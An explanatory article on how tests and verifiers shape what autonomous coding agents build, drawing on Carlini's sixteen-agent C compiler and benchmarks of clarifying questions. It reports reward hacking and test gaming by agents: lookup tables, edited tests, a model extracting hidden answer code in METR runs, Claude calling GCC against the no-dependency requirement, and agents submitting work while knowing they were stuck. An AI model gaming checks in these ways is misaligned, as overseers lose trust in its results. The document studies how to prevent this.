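# Designing tests and environments so that autonomous coding agents solve the intended problem

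## How an autonomous coding agent comes to solve the wrong problem

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. A person describes the task in ordinary language, such as "add refunds to the shop's checkout". The agent finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the program and continues until it judges the work finished. With earlier coding tools, a programmer asked for a function, got one back within seconds or minutes, looked at it and asked for a correction. Autonomous agents take on jobs that last hours or days, and nobody watches them for most of that time.

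A coding agent's final program depends heavily on the checks the agent works against. If those checks are wrong or cover too little, the agent can deliver a program that passes all of them but isn't what the person wanted.

### The loop and its supervisor

The *agent scaffold* is the software around the model, namely the loop, the prompts and the tools. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model responds with an action, such as opening a file, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the output to the model's next input. In a typical round, the agent reads some code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. The rounds continue until the model stops or the scaffold cuts it off.

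A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The instructions, the code and the test output all have to share this space. A *session* is one run of the agent that starts with the window empty. Long projects take many sessions, and a new session has nothing from earlier ones except what they saved in files. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a scaffold of a few lines that restarts Claude, Anthropic's model, each time it finishes a task. Every session begins in a fresh container (an isolated working copy of a computer system), so Carlini instructed the agents to keep progress notes for the next session.

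The *verifier* is whatever decides that a piece of work counts as done. It can be a test suite, a second model acting as judge, a person, or a mixture of these. A programmer who sits with the agent is part of the verifier, because she might notice the checkout offering a refund on a three-year-old coat and object, even though no test covers that case. When she leaves, only the automated checks remain to catch such mistakes. Carlini, who had sixteen agents write a C compiler without this kind of supervision, concluded that the verifier must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, which he says is rarely the case. OpenAI seems to have had a similar experience with its own research agents, whose finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, according to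 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

The nonprofit METR measures how long agents can work alone by how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time, a measure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November 2026 update puts frontier models at about a human work week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's real research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam requires an 80% success rate instead and gets task lengths of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable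 tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

Writers in this field use the word "harness" for different things. Carlini uses it in a single article for both the loop that restarts Claude and the programs that run the compiler's tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the "Codex harness" is the agent scaffold around OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, uses the word more broadly, for all the tooling and practices that keep agents in check. Below, "harness" always means the *test harness*, the programs that run the software under test, compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour and report the result.

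The wide sense is useful here only because it shows that an agent can work under strict rules about how code should look and still build the wrong thing. An OpenAI team described building a product of over a million lines without typing any code by hand. The team had built custom checks on the code's structure, a knowledge base for the agents and periodic clean-up runs. Böckeler, commenting on that account, wrote that it lacked verification of functionality and behaviour, which is the most important control.

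The *environment* is everything the agent can read, run or change while it works: the repository (the project's files and their history), the tools, tests, documents and logs, and the network if the agent has access.

### From intention to tests

The *intended behaviour* of a program is what the person who set the task wants, including what they did not write down. Some of it goes into a *specification*, the written or executable statement of what the software must do. Somebody, possibly the agent itself, turns the specification into tests. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the output with an expected value. The expected value comes from a *test oracle*, which can be a person's own calculation, a published standard, or a *reference implementation* (an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct). Finally, the agent writes code that satisfies the tests.

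intended behaviour → specification → tests → program

Part of the intention can be lost at each step between the person and the agent. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026), a paper about the signals developers use to train coding agents, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want. People often cannot spell out their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission, and nobody can list the counterexamples in advance. The team builds training tasks from real changes to GitHub projects. The full intention behind a change may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or the maintainers' expectations, so the text the agent receives contains only part of it.

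The next step, from specification to tests, can go wrong in other ways. A test suite covers a finite number of inputs, its oracle can be wrong, and some tests check behavior that the specification doesn't require. To catch such tasks, the Qwen Team had a language model explore each one and judge whether the instruction expresses the intended task clearly enough and whether the tests match the instruction. They compared its verdicts with human annotations using the F1 score, which combines how many of the verdicts were right with how many cases the judge caught and has a maximum of 100. The judge scored 91 to 95 on clarity, depending on the set-up, and 75 to 81 on the match between instruction and tests. This judge, at least, was better at spotting vague instructions than mismatched tests, which the team attributes to the need to work out from the source code what the tests really cover.

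A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* accepts wrong software, and a *false fail* rejects correct software. The Qwen Team, like much of the literature, calls these false positives and false negatives. A false fail is probably the safer mistake when a person is supervising, because they can look at the failure and dismiss it. But an unattended agent is likely to treat the failure as a bug and keep changing code that was already correct.

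### A refund function, three ways wrong

The following example is invented. A shop wants a function `refund(price, days)`, with all amounts in cents, and gives the agent a specification of two sentences:

> Return the amount to pay back for an item that a customer returns `days` days after buying it. Refund the full price up to and including day 30, and half the price after that.

It comes with three tests:

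- `refund(2000, 10)` should give 2000
- `refund(5000, 30)` should give 5000
- `refund(8000, 45)` should give 4000

The obvious program returns the full price if `days` is at most 30 and half the price otherwise. It passes all three tests.

Now suppose the shop accepts no returns after day 90. The staff all know this, so nobody thought to write it down. The obvious program refunds 4000 cents for an 8000-cent coat returned on day 400. The agent followed its instructions exactly and the tests match them, but the software is wrong. This false pass originates at the first arrow in the chain, and more tests written from the same two sentences would not have prevented it.

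Suppose instead that whoever wrote the second test mistakenly counted day 30 as late and entered 2500 as the expected value. The obvious program follows the specification on this point but fails the test, so this is a false fail. A careful agent might report the conflict, if its instructions allow it. It might also change "at most 30" to "less than 30". All three tests would then pass, but every customer who comes back on day 30 would lose half the money.

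The last way of going wrong is possible even with the correct value restored. In the tests, the two cheaper items get a full refund and the expensive one gets half. A program that halves any price above 6000 cents and ignores the days passes every test. So does a lookup table that contains the three tested inputs with their answers and returns 0 for anything else.

Here is how the programs do on the original tests and on two inputs that no test covers, given what the shop really wants:

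| Program | Three tests | 4000 cents, day 60 | 4000 cents, day 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop wants | pass | 2000 | 0 |
| Follows the specification | pass | 2000 | 2000 (wrong) |
| Halves prices above 6000 | pass | 4000 (wrong) | 4000 (wrong) |
| Lookup table | pass | 0 (wrong) | 0 |

The lookup table gets day 400 right, by accident.

Professional test-writers have similar problems. When METR (2026) revised its suite of software tasks in January, it generally changed or removed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or the task was easy to reward-hack.

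### What a test report leaves out

The programs in the table came about in different ways. The one that follows the specification is an *honest misunderstanding*, because the agent tried to do the task as described but the description was incomplete. The program that halves high prices is a case of *overfitting*, a term from statistics for a rule that fits the known cases and fails on new ones. An agent that has three examples to go by and keeps editing until the failures disappear can settle on the wrong pattern without any intent to cheat. *Reward hacking* means satisfying the verifier without producing the intended behaviour. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for success. An agent is reward hacking if it has read the refund rule but writes the lookup table anyway because the table will pass, or if it edits the tests.

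In practice, there is no sharp line between overfitting and reward hacking. The Qwen Team distinguishes reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits an opening, from an ordinary false pass, which arises passively from gaps in the tests. But the team's list of seven behaviours to watch for hacking includes overfitting to *visible tests*, the ones an agent can run while it works. An automated review flagged this overfitting in 30% of runs by the model Qwen-Turbo on training tasks, more often than any other behaviour on the list. Overfitting doesn't seem to have helped, since the flagged runs passed their task's tests 51.6% of the time, against 60.0% for all the model's runs. But this is only a correlation, and agents may well resort to overfitting when a task is too hard for them.

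A test report lists only whether each test passed, and that list is identical for every program in the table. The Qwen Team points out that such tests evaluate the final state of the code and provide no information about how the agent arrived at it.

Testing more inputs catches some of these failures. *Held-out tests* are tests that the developers keep from the agent and use only to judge the result. A gap between the scores on visible and held-out tests is a measurable sign of overfitting. A held-out test for day 60 would expose both the lookup table and the program that halves high prices, but it wouldn't show which was a deliberate shortcut. Someone would have to read the session record to judge that, and even then the motive may be unclear. Held-out tests written from the same specification would not reveal the missing 90-day rule, so someone who knows the shop has to notice it. These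 problems need different repairs, because a better specification can supply a missing rule but can't stop an agent from copying answers out of the tests.

Stronger models may be less prone to honest misunderstanding, which is one part of the problem. A model that knows how shops work might guess that refunds stop at some point, or at least ask. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, is substantially better at understanding what users intend. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems and has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement.

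Reward hacking gives less reason for optimism, because a more capable agent is also better at finding loopholes. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was measuring how long a task the model could complete, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating attempts.

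## A C compiler written by sixteen unattended agents

Carlini's remark about a nearly perfect verifier comes from a project in which agents wrote a new C compiler in the language Rust. The project is useful to study because he published his reasons for changing the tests and other programmers have since examined the result. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini required this one to be written from scratch, depend on no other software, optimise the code it produced and be compatible with GCC, the standard free C compiler, which has been in development since 1987. It also had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is mostly written in C. He settled some points of the design and left the details to the agents.

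Sixteen copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the compiler for two weeks in early 2026, without internet access. They used nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent, so each agent would have started a fresh session every two to three hours if it ran continuously. The project cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust.

### The loop and the locks

The script restarts Claude in an endless loop, with the same prompt each time, and logs every session. The prompt describes the problem and tells the agent to break it into small pieces, track what it is working on, decide what to do next and keep going until the program is perfect. An agent has no way to declare the project finished. One agent ended its loop by accident when it ran a command that killed every running shell, including the one running the loop.

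Each agent works in its own container on its own copy of the code. The agents combine their work in a shared repository using git, a program that records changes to a project and merges changes from different people. To stop two agents from doing the same job, Carlini had them lock tasks with text files. An agent about to write the code for `if` statements adds a file called `parse_if_statement.txt` to the folder `current_tasks`. If a second agent tries to claim the same task, git reports a conflict and the second agent has to choose another task. When the first agent finishes, it fetches the others' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes the lock.

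There was no manager agent, and the agents had no other way to communicate. Each usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. He gave a few of them standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler, making its output more efficient, criticising the design and writing documentation.

### Test output for a reader with no memory

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they give. He began with test suites that compiler engineers had already written, including GCC's "torture tests", a large collection of awkward C programs. He added scripts that build open-source packages and check the results. Then he watched for the mistakes Claude was making and wrote new tests to catch them.

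He also had to change how the tests reported their results. A person can skim thousands of lines of test output, but in an agent's context window they crowd out the code and the instructions. Carlini's rule is that the harness prints a few lines at most and sends the details to a log file. For each failure, the log puts the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that agents see both when they search with `grep`, which prints only matching lines. The harness also calculates the totals in advance so that agents don't have to count failures themselves.

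Claude also can't tell how long anything takes, and Carlini found that it will run tests for hours instead of making progress. So the harness has a `--fast` option, on by default, that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differs between agents, but each agent reruns the same one every time. This lets the agent distinguish a *regression*, a change that breaks something that used to work, from a failure that was there all along.

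Each agent runs a different sample of the tests, so the others are supposed to catch what it misses. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests, but sixteen samples of 1% would cover only about 15%. Full coverage therefore requires either fresh samples over time or regular runs of the whole suite.

Near the end of the project, Claude frequently broke existing features when adding new ones. Carlini responded with *continuous integration*, which automatically builds and tests every change, and with stricter enforcement so that new changes could not break existing code. Such checks can keep a bad change out of the shared code, but the agent still has to find a good one. The problem evidently persisted, because Carlini still lists frequent breakage among the reasons he couldn't get the compiler much further.

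All of this is one engineer's experience with one project. Carlini did not compare runs with and without each measure, so it is unknown how much the short output or the sampling contributed.

### Why the kernel stopped all sixteen agents

While the test suite had many unrelated failures, the sixteen agents could easily share the work by each taking a different failing test. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite or the language Lua. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel and got stuck.

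The kernel consists of thousands of files, but testing it gives only one result, pass or fail. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it in its own copy and then overwrote the other agents' fixes. The locks didn't help because there was only one task to lock, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini got around this by using GCC, which already compiles the kernel correctly. A C compiler translates each file separately, and a linker then joins the results, so output from two compilers can be combined if both follow the same conventions. Carlini's new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

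Suppose the kernel has 1,024 files and the new compiler miscompiles exactly one of them. The first test compiles files 1 to 512 with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel breaks, the problem file is among the first 512, and if it works, the problem file is in the other half. Either way, 512 candidates remain. The second test leaves 256, the third leaves 128, and the tenth leaves one.

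Suppose that 32 of the 1,024 files are bad. Compiling all of them with the new compiler produces a broken kernel without showing which files are responsible. But an agent that gives the new compiler 32 files at random will get, on average, one of the bad ones. If it gets none, the kernel works and the agent draws again. Another agent draws a different 32 files and will usually find a different bug, so the sixteen agents can again work on separate problems.

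Halving fails when two files cause trouble only in combination. Suppose file 100 passes a number to file 900 in a storage slot twice as wide as the number. The new compiler wrongly leaves garbage in the unused half of the slot when it sends a number, and wrongly reads the whole slot when it receives one. GCC clears the unused half when sending and ignores it when receiving. The number therefore arrives intact if GCC compiles either file, and the kernel breaks only when the new compiler compiles both.

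| Files given to the new compiler | Does the kernel work? |
|---|---|
| all 1,024 | no |
| 1–512 | yes |
| 513–1,024 | yes |
| all except 1–256 | yes |
| all except 257–512 | no |
| all except 257–768 | no |

Each half works alone, so a search that only tests halves would find nothing wrong. *Delta debugging* also tests what happens when a small piece is left out. Leaving out files 1 to 256 makes the kernel work, so something in that piece is necessary for the failure. Leaving out files 257 to 512 makes no difference, so those files can be ruled out, and so can the next 256. That leaves 512 files, which the procedure cuts into smaller pieces and tests in the same way. In this example, nine such rounds narrow 1,024 files down to the pair that causes the failure, though each round takes several builds instead of one.

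Carlini reports that he needed delta debugging for this kind of pair after the agents had fixed the files that failed individually. The whole method requires a second compiler that is known to work, and most software projects have no equivalent.

### What the compiler could do

The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests. According to Carlini, it can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, and it also compiles SQLite, the PostgreSQL database, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. These real programs are better evidence than the test suite results, because the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large project.

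The compiler does all the compiling of the Linux kernel itself on ARM and RISC-V, but on x86 it calls GCC for the code that runs in the old 16-bit mode in which the processor starts up. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version came to over 60. Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, and he says that Claude "simply cheats here". A test that only checks whether the kernel boots would accept this.

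The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video. This may explain why an independent tester had less success. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that all 2,844 C files in the tester's kernel configuration compiled without an error, but the linker then gave about 40,784 errors and produced no kernel.

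Carlini also concedes that the compiled programs run slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The difference varies by program. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, a simulator of a simple theoretical computer ran 12% faster when compiled with Claude's compiler than with unoptimised GCC. In *CCC vs GCC*, SQLite compiled with Claude's compiler answered every query correctly but took 737 times as long as the unoptimised GCC build to finish a benchmark (two hours and six minutes against 10.3 seconds).

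Most of that factor comes from one of the 42 database operations, which took 7,432 seconds, almost the entire two hours. The GCC version did the same operation in 0.047 seconds. The tester attributes the difference to a slow loop that runs about a billion times. But no ordinary processor could run that loop a billion times in 0.047 seconds, so the GCC version probably searched the data in a different and much shorter way. If so, the new compiler may have miscompiled part of SQLite in a way that changes how SQLite searches but not the answer it returns, and a test that compares only the answers would miss the error.

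The tests seem to have missed optimisation in general in the same way. Compilers have a setting for how much to optimise, and the tester found that Claude's compiler accepts the setting but ignores it, producing byte-for-byte identical output. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a veteran compiler writer reports finding code for one standard optimisation, which avoids calculating the same expression twice, but no sign of it in the compiled programs he checked. Those programs still give the right results, but more slowly. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and had an agent working on efficient output, but his account mentions no test that measures speed.

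The news article *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* points out that the $20,000 leaves out the cost of training the model, Carlini's own labour, and the decades that compiler engineers spent on the test suites and reference compilers. It therefore calls the claim of autonomous work "dubious". That seems a little harsh, since no person worked alongside the agents as they wrote the code. But people certainly did contribute, and most of their work went into the environment.

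### Signs of the test suite in the code

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, read the compiler's source code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he compares it to a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He also thinks several of its design choices suggest "optimization toward passing tests" rather than toward the general solutions a person would build.

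Lattner gives three examples. The optimiser works by rereading the text of the compiler's output instead of using a proper internal representation of the program. The parser, which analyses the structure of the source code, gets some unusual cases wrong and handles errors badly. And the compiler appears to have whatever its tests need written directly into it, instead of processing the system's header files, which declare the standard functions that C programs use. He considers this last flaw the big problem and expects the compiler won't generalise well beyond its test suite.

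The first bug report seemed to confirm Lattner's description. *CCC vs GCC* recounts that within hours of the release, a user found that the example in the project's instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", did not compile on a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux because the compiler wasn't looking in the right folders for two standard header files. Presumably it had found what it needed in the agents' containers. However, the error message refers to line 34 of the system's `stdio.h`, so the compiler was reading at least some system headers, and Lattner's description may be too strong.

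Shape of Code found a different gap. Rare features of C, such as complex numbers and odd rules about the scope of names, worked well. But the compiler accepts many programs that the language forbids, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record or declare two variables with the same name in the same scope. The reviewer blames the training data, which consists of code that compiles and so contains no such mistakes. The tests are just as plausible a cause. The kernel, SQLite and the other packages are all valid C, so a compiler can pass those tests without ever rejecting a program. He mentions a free collection of tests for the 80 relevant clauses of the C standard, which the project could have added.

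The best evidence on whether the compiler generalises comes from Csmith and YARPGen, tools that generate random C programs to find compiler bugs. YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print, while Csmith relies on comparing the results of two compilers. The generated programs serve as held-out tests because they did not exist when the agents were working. A user of Claude's compiler reported that it silently produced wrong programs for 14 of 101 Csmith inputs and 5 of 101 YARPGen inputs, far more than you would expect from its 99% pass rate.

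Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both tools, then tried to find out how extensive the problems were. He ran YARPGen, shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the compiler bug it exposed. One of these programs divides 3,357,492,005 by three and prints the answer, which was wrong. Most of the bugs were similarly basic confusions between signed and unsigned numbers or between 32-bit and 64-bit ones. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the standard carefully.

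After eleven fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no further error. Neither did about 200,000 from Csmith, which had not been used in making the fixes. If the agents had tailored the whole compiler to its test suite, eleven small fixes should not have been enough, and Regehr says that it could easily have turned out that way. His result suggests that the tests left holes in a design that was otherwise fairly general. It doesn't refute Lattner entirely, because the two tools' programs cover only part of the C language and include none of the invalid programs that Shape of Code tried.

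Another compiler written by an agent shows the same pattern. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, a compiler whose development relied on one small set of benchmark programs. Most of his random tests exposed either a bug or an optimisation that Axon's proof checker rejected. After an agent made a small number of repairs, new random tests produced neither kind of failure. Rinard concludes that the development had left isolated defects but no systematic reward hacking, a conclusion that depends on the tests being new. By contrast, in *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), the developers of a third agent-written compiler fixed all six miscompilations found in a set of 100 Csmith programs, but checked the fixes on the same 100 programs. Their result shows that the fixes worked on those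 programs but gives little evidence about others.

Lattner's preference for general solutions over patches came up again in a later project that kept a person involved. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents ported a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness to the language Lean. An agent recommended local repairs to the part that decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, but the person in charge proposed rebuilding that part along the lines of the original compiler. The agent did so and reported that all 139 applicable tests passed, although the paper cautions that this doesn't prove the change was necessary or better.

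Regehr's supervision also mattered the one time his test was at fault. The C standard leaves the result of certain operations undefined, so two correct compilers can produce different results. One of the programs he had shortened contained such an operation by mistake, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix a bug that didn't exist. Regehr noticed easily enough and threw the work away, but nobody would have been there to do so in Carlini's loop.

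## Incomplete specifications and when to ask

A C compiler is unusually well specified. The language has a published standard, and where the standard is unclear, a programmer can check what GCC does. Most requests to a coding agent are more like the two sentences about refunds, where nobody had written down the 90-day limit. An agent that reaches such a gap usually fills it with a plausible default and seldom mentions that there was a choice.

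Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, calls a choice an *implicit assumption* if the prompt doesn't state it, the code depends on it, and a different choice would also have satisfied the prompt but made the program behave differently. In one example, the prompt was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote seven lines of code that return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stop at the first pair, and return an empty list if there is no pair. These choices are all reasonable, but a program that uses the positions as if they were the numbers can produce wrong results without any error message.

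Some defaults are also unsafe. In Wu's example of a login system, the generated code hashes passwords with MD5, which is too weak for this, and issues session tokens that never expire. The code would still pass a test that only checks whether the right password works. Across 180 tasks, Wu counted two to five assumptions per program, with an average of 3.8. Most were about which inputs the program accepts and how it reports errors. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary requests may require fewer assumptions.

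### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory requirements

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a specification. A requirement is *missing* if the agent needs a fact that nobody supplied. For example, a database query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how quick. A requirement is *ambiguous* if it has several valid readings, like a request for "countries in the Middle East", since people disagree about which countries belong. Requirements are *contradictory* if no program can satisfy them all. For example, one of the benchmark's specifications requires keeping only the strongest confidence rating for each security vulnerability, but also requires keeping every rating.

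An agent can't easily overlook a missing threshold, because it has to put some number in the code. An ambiguous phrase is easier to miss, since it seems clear to a reader who thinks of only one meaning. A contradiction is often visible in the text, but resolving it takes someone with the authority to decide which requirement takes priority. The next section covers the separate problem of tests that conflict with a clear specification. In HiL-Bench, 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions, but the designers controlled this mix, so it doesn't show how common each kind is in practice.

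### A hundred freelance jobs with a simulated client

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much worse agents perform when they start from an incomplete request. The team, some of whom work for the freelance platform Upwork, took 100 software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. GPT-6 Astra read each original request and the messages between the client and freelancer, and identified the job's essential requirements, including some that the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements and the tests agreed.

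The agent starts with the incomplete request and a folder of project files. It can read the files and question a simulated client, a second model that has the complete requirements but also has instructions to answer only what the agent asks. If the agent asks for everything at once, the client tells it to pick a topic. Another model checks each reply before the agent receives it. When the agent decides it has enough information, the conversation ends and it must write the software. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

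GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 100 tasks, the most of the nine models. Claude Opus 5 passed 63, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60, and the other six passed between 39 and 57. The margin of error is about plus or minus nine points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

For two inexpensive models, the team also ran the same tasks with no client at all and with the complete requirements supplied at the start:

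| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but it closed only 62% of the gap between the first and last columns for Luna and just over half of it for Flash. The agents probably stopped asking too soon. The rules set no limit on questions, but across the nine models, the agents had fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they ended the conversation.

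The 6% probably exaggerates how badly an agent guesses. The acceptance tests call the program using particular names and data formats, and an agent that never speaks to the client can't know all of these. A useful program could fail because one field has the wrong name. Even without a client, Luna satisfied 37.5% of the individual requirements, but a typical task has about five, and failing any one of them fails the task.

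Complete requirements also seem to have helped at least as much as a better model. Luna passed 75% of the tasks with complete requirements, and Astra passed 67% when it had to ask questions, a difference within the margin of error. In the runs with questions, Luna cost about 10 cents per task and Astra cost $5.39.

Real clients would probably be less helpful than this one, which had the requirements in writing and was always available. Even so, the reviewing model sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies, and over half of those 561 were wrong.

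Both models still failed at least a quarter of the tasks when they had the complete requirements, so some of the difficulty lies in the programming. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 45,769 repair tasks in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* The best predictors of failure were how scattered the necessary changes were and the size of the repository. The wording of the request had a visible effect only on tasks of medium difficulty. However, they measured wording by features such as sentence length and unclear pronouns, which don't show whether the request leaves out a necessary fact.

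### Knowing a requirement and implementing it

When a test fails, the agent may never have learned the requirement, or may have learned it but written faulty code. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues made two copies of the agent at the end of each conversation. One copy wrote the software, while the other answered questions about how the software should behave, 512 in all. The copies had to be separate because a question about, say, refunds for cancelled bookings would reveal to the agent that the client cares about them.

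When an agent's answer was correct, its code passed the corresponding tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong. So agents that understand a requirement usually implement it, but not always. In one task, Luna correctly answered that the program should report an error if the historical data was malformed, and return an empty result if the history was valid but empty. But its code first converted any input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list, so the program never reported the error.

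In another task, Luna's answer didn't say what a filter should do when nothing matches, but its code correctly returned an empty result. Luna may have worked this out while programming.

For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agents answered questions about the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed. Asking the client more questions wouldn't prevent these failures, but writing a test from each clarified requirement might. The agents also gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. A client could catch some of these misunderstandings by having the agent restate the requirements in its own words before it writes code.

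### Which questions are worth asking

People have limited patience for questions, so an agent should ask about what matters most. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined 112 bug reports that experts had rated as badly underspecified and found six kinds of missing information: what error occurred, what should have happened instead, how to implement the fix, outside documents, the steps that reproduce the bug, and software versions.

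They then removed some of this information from complete reports and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. A kind's Shapley value is the average change in predicted success when it is added to each combination of the other kinds. Error information scored highest at 0.18, followed by implementation details at 0.10, while expected behaviour scored 0.06. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

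The paper also argues that people often leave out information that matters less, but its figures are inconsistent. In its table, error information was missing from 65% of the reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps the two figures. If the table is right, people most often omit error information, which is also the most important kind.

This ranking applies to repairs, where an error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty line. A client ordering new software has no error message to provide, so the expected behaviour presumably matters much more.

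An important question is useless if the user can't answer it. The team counted a question as answerable if the shortened report lacked the answer and the full report contained it. Answerable questions tended to ask for something a user can see or do, such as copying the error output or looking up the Python version. An example of an unanswerable question is "What is the middleware execution order?", which concerns the program's internals. As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

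The team trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. On 250 reports, it raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% with no questions to 36.8% with an average of three per report. The agent reached 41.6% when given the full reports, so the questions closed three quarters of the gap. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions and reached 35.6%, only three fewer reports solved, so the training mainly saved the user's time. When the team trained the model without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was only 24.4%.

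*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) instead measured the burden on the user by how many exchanges a model needed to obtain a missing detail in small programming exercises. The most efficient of eleven models needed 1.5 exchanges on average, and the least efficient needed 2.4.

### Whether agents notice that they should ask

In the experiments so far, the researchers told the agents to ask questions, but an agent at work has to notice for itself that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) gave agents either a complete bug report or a vague summary and recorded whether they asked about it. When the instructions allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the vague summaries. When the instructions described questions as critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly on 3% of the complete reports.

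Other models responded differently to the same instructions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything. Llama 3.1 70B, with moderate encouragement, asked about nearly every report, even complete ones. Developers therefore need to test an instruction to ask on the model that will do the work. When the team made questions compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, so it evidently made good use of the answers.

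These models date from 2024 and 2025, but Trinh and colleagues found that models from early 2026 still had trouble. Their benchmark, HiL-Bench, has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, and a tool that supplies a missing fact if the agent asks about it. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 69% of the time with full information and 9% when it had to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85% to 5% and GPT-5.4 from 67% to 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on the database tasks, where it fell from 91% to 39%.

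These sharp drops look worse than they are because the designers required an agent to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a task only 13% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but it is also low, at 24% to 36% on the programming tasks.

The GPT models failed mostly because they acted on wrong beliefs and rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude often noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for useful questions and a small penalty for irrelevant ones. It got better at asking and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. This suggests that developers could train agents to ask more sensibly, and newer models may already be better at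 it. But in SWE-Clar, the newest models failed to get full explanations of about half or more of the hidden requirements, even though they were told to ask.

### The cost of an interruption and the cost of a wrong guess

Whether an agent should ask depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that its default is wrong, the cost *W* of a wrong guess, and the cost *c* of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

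*p* × *W* > *c*

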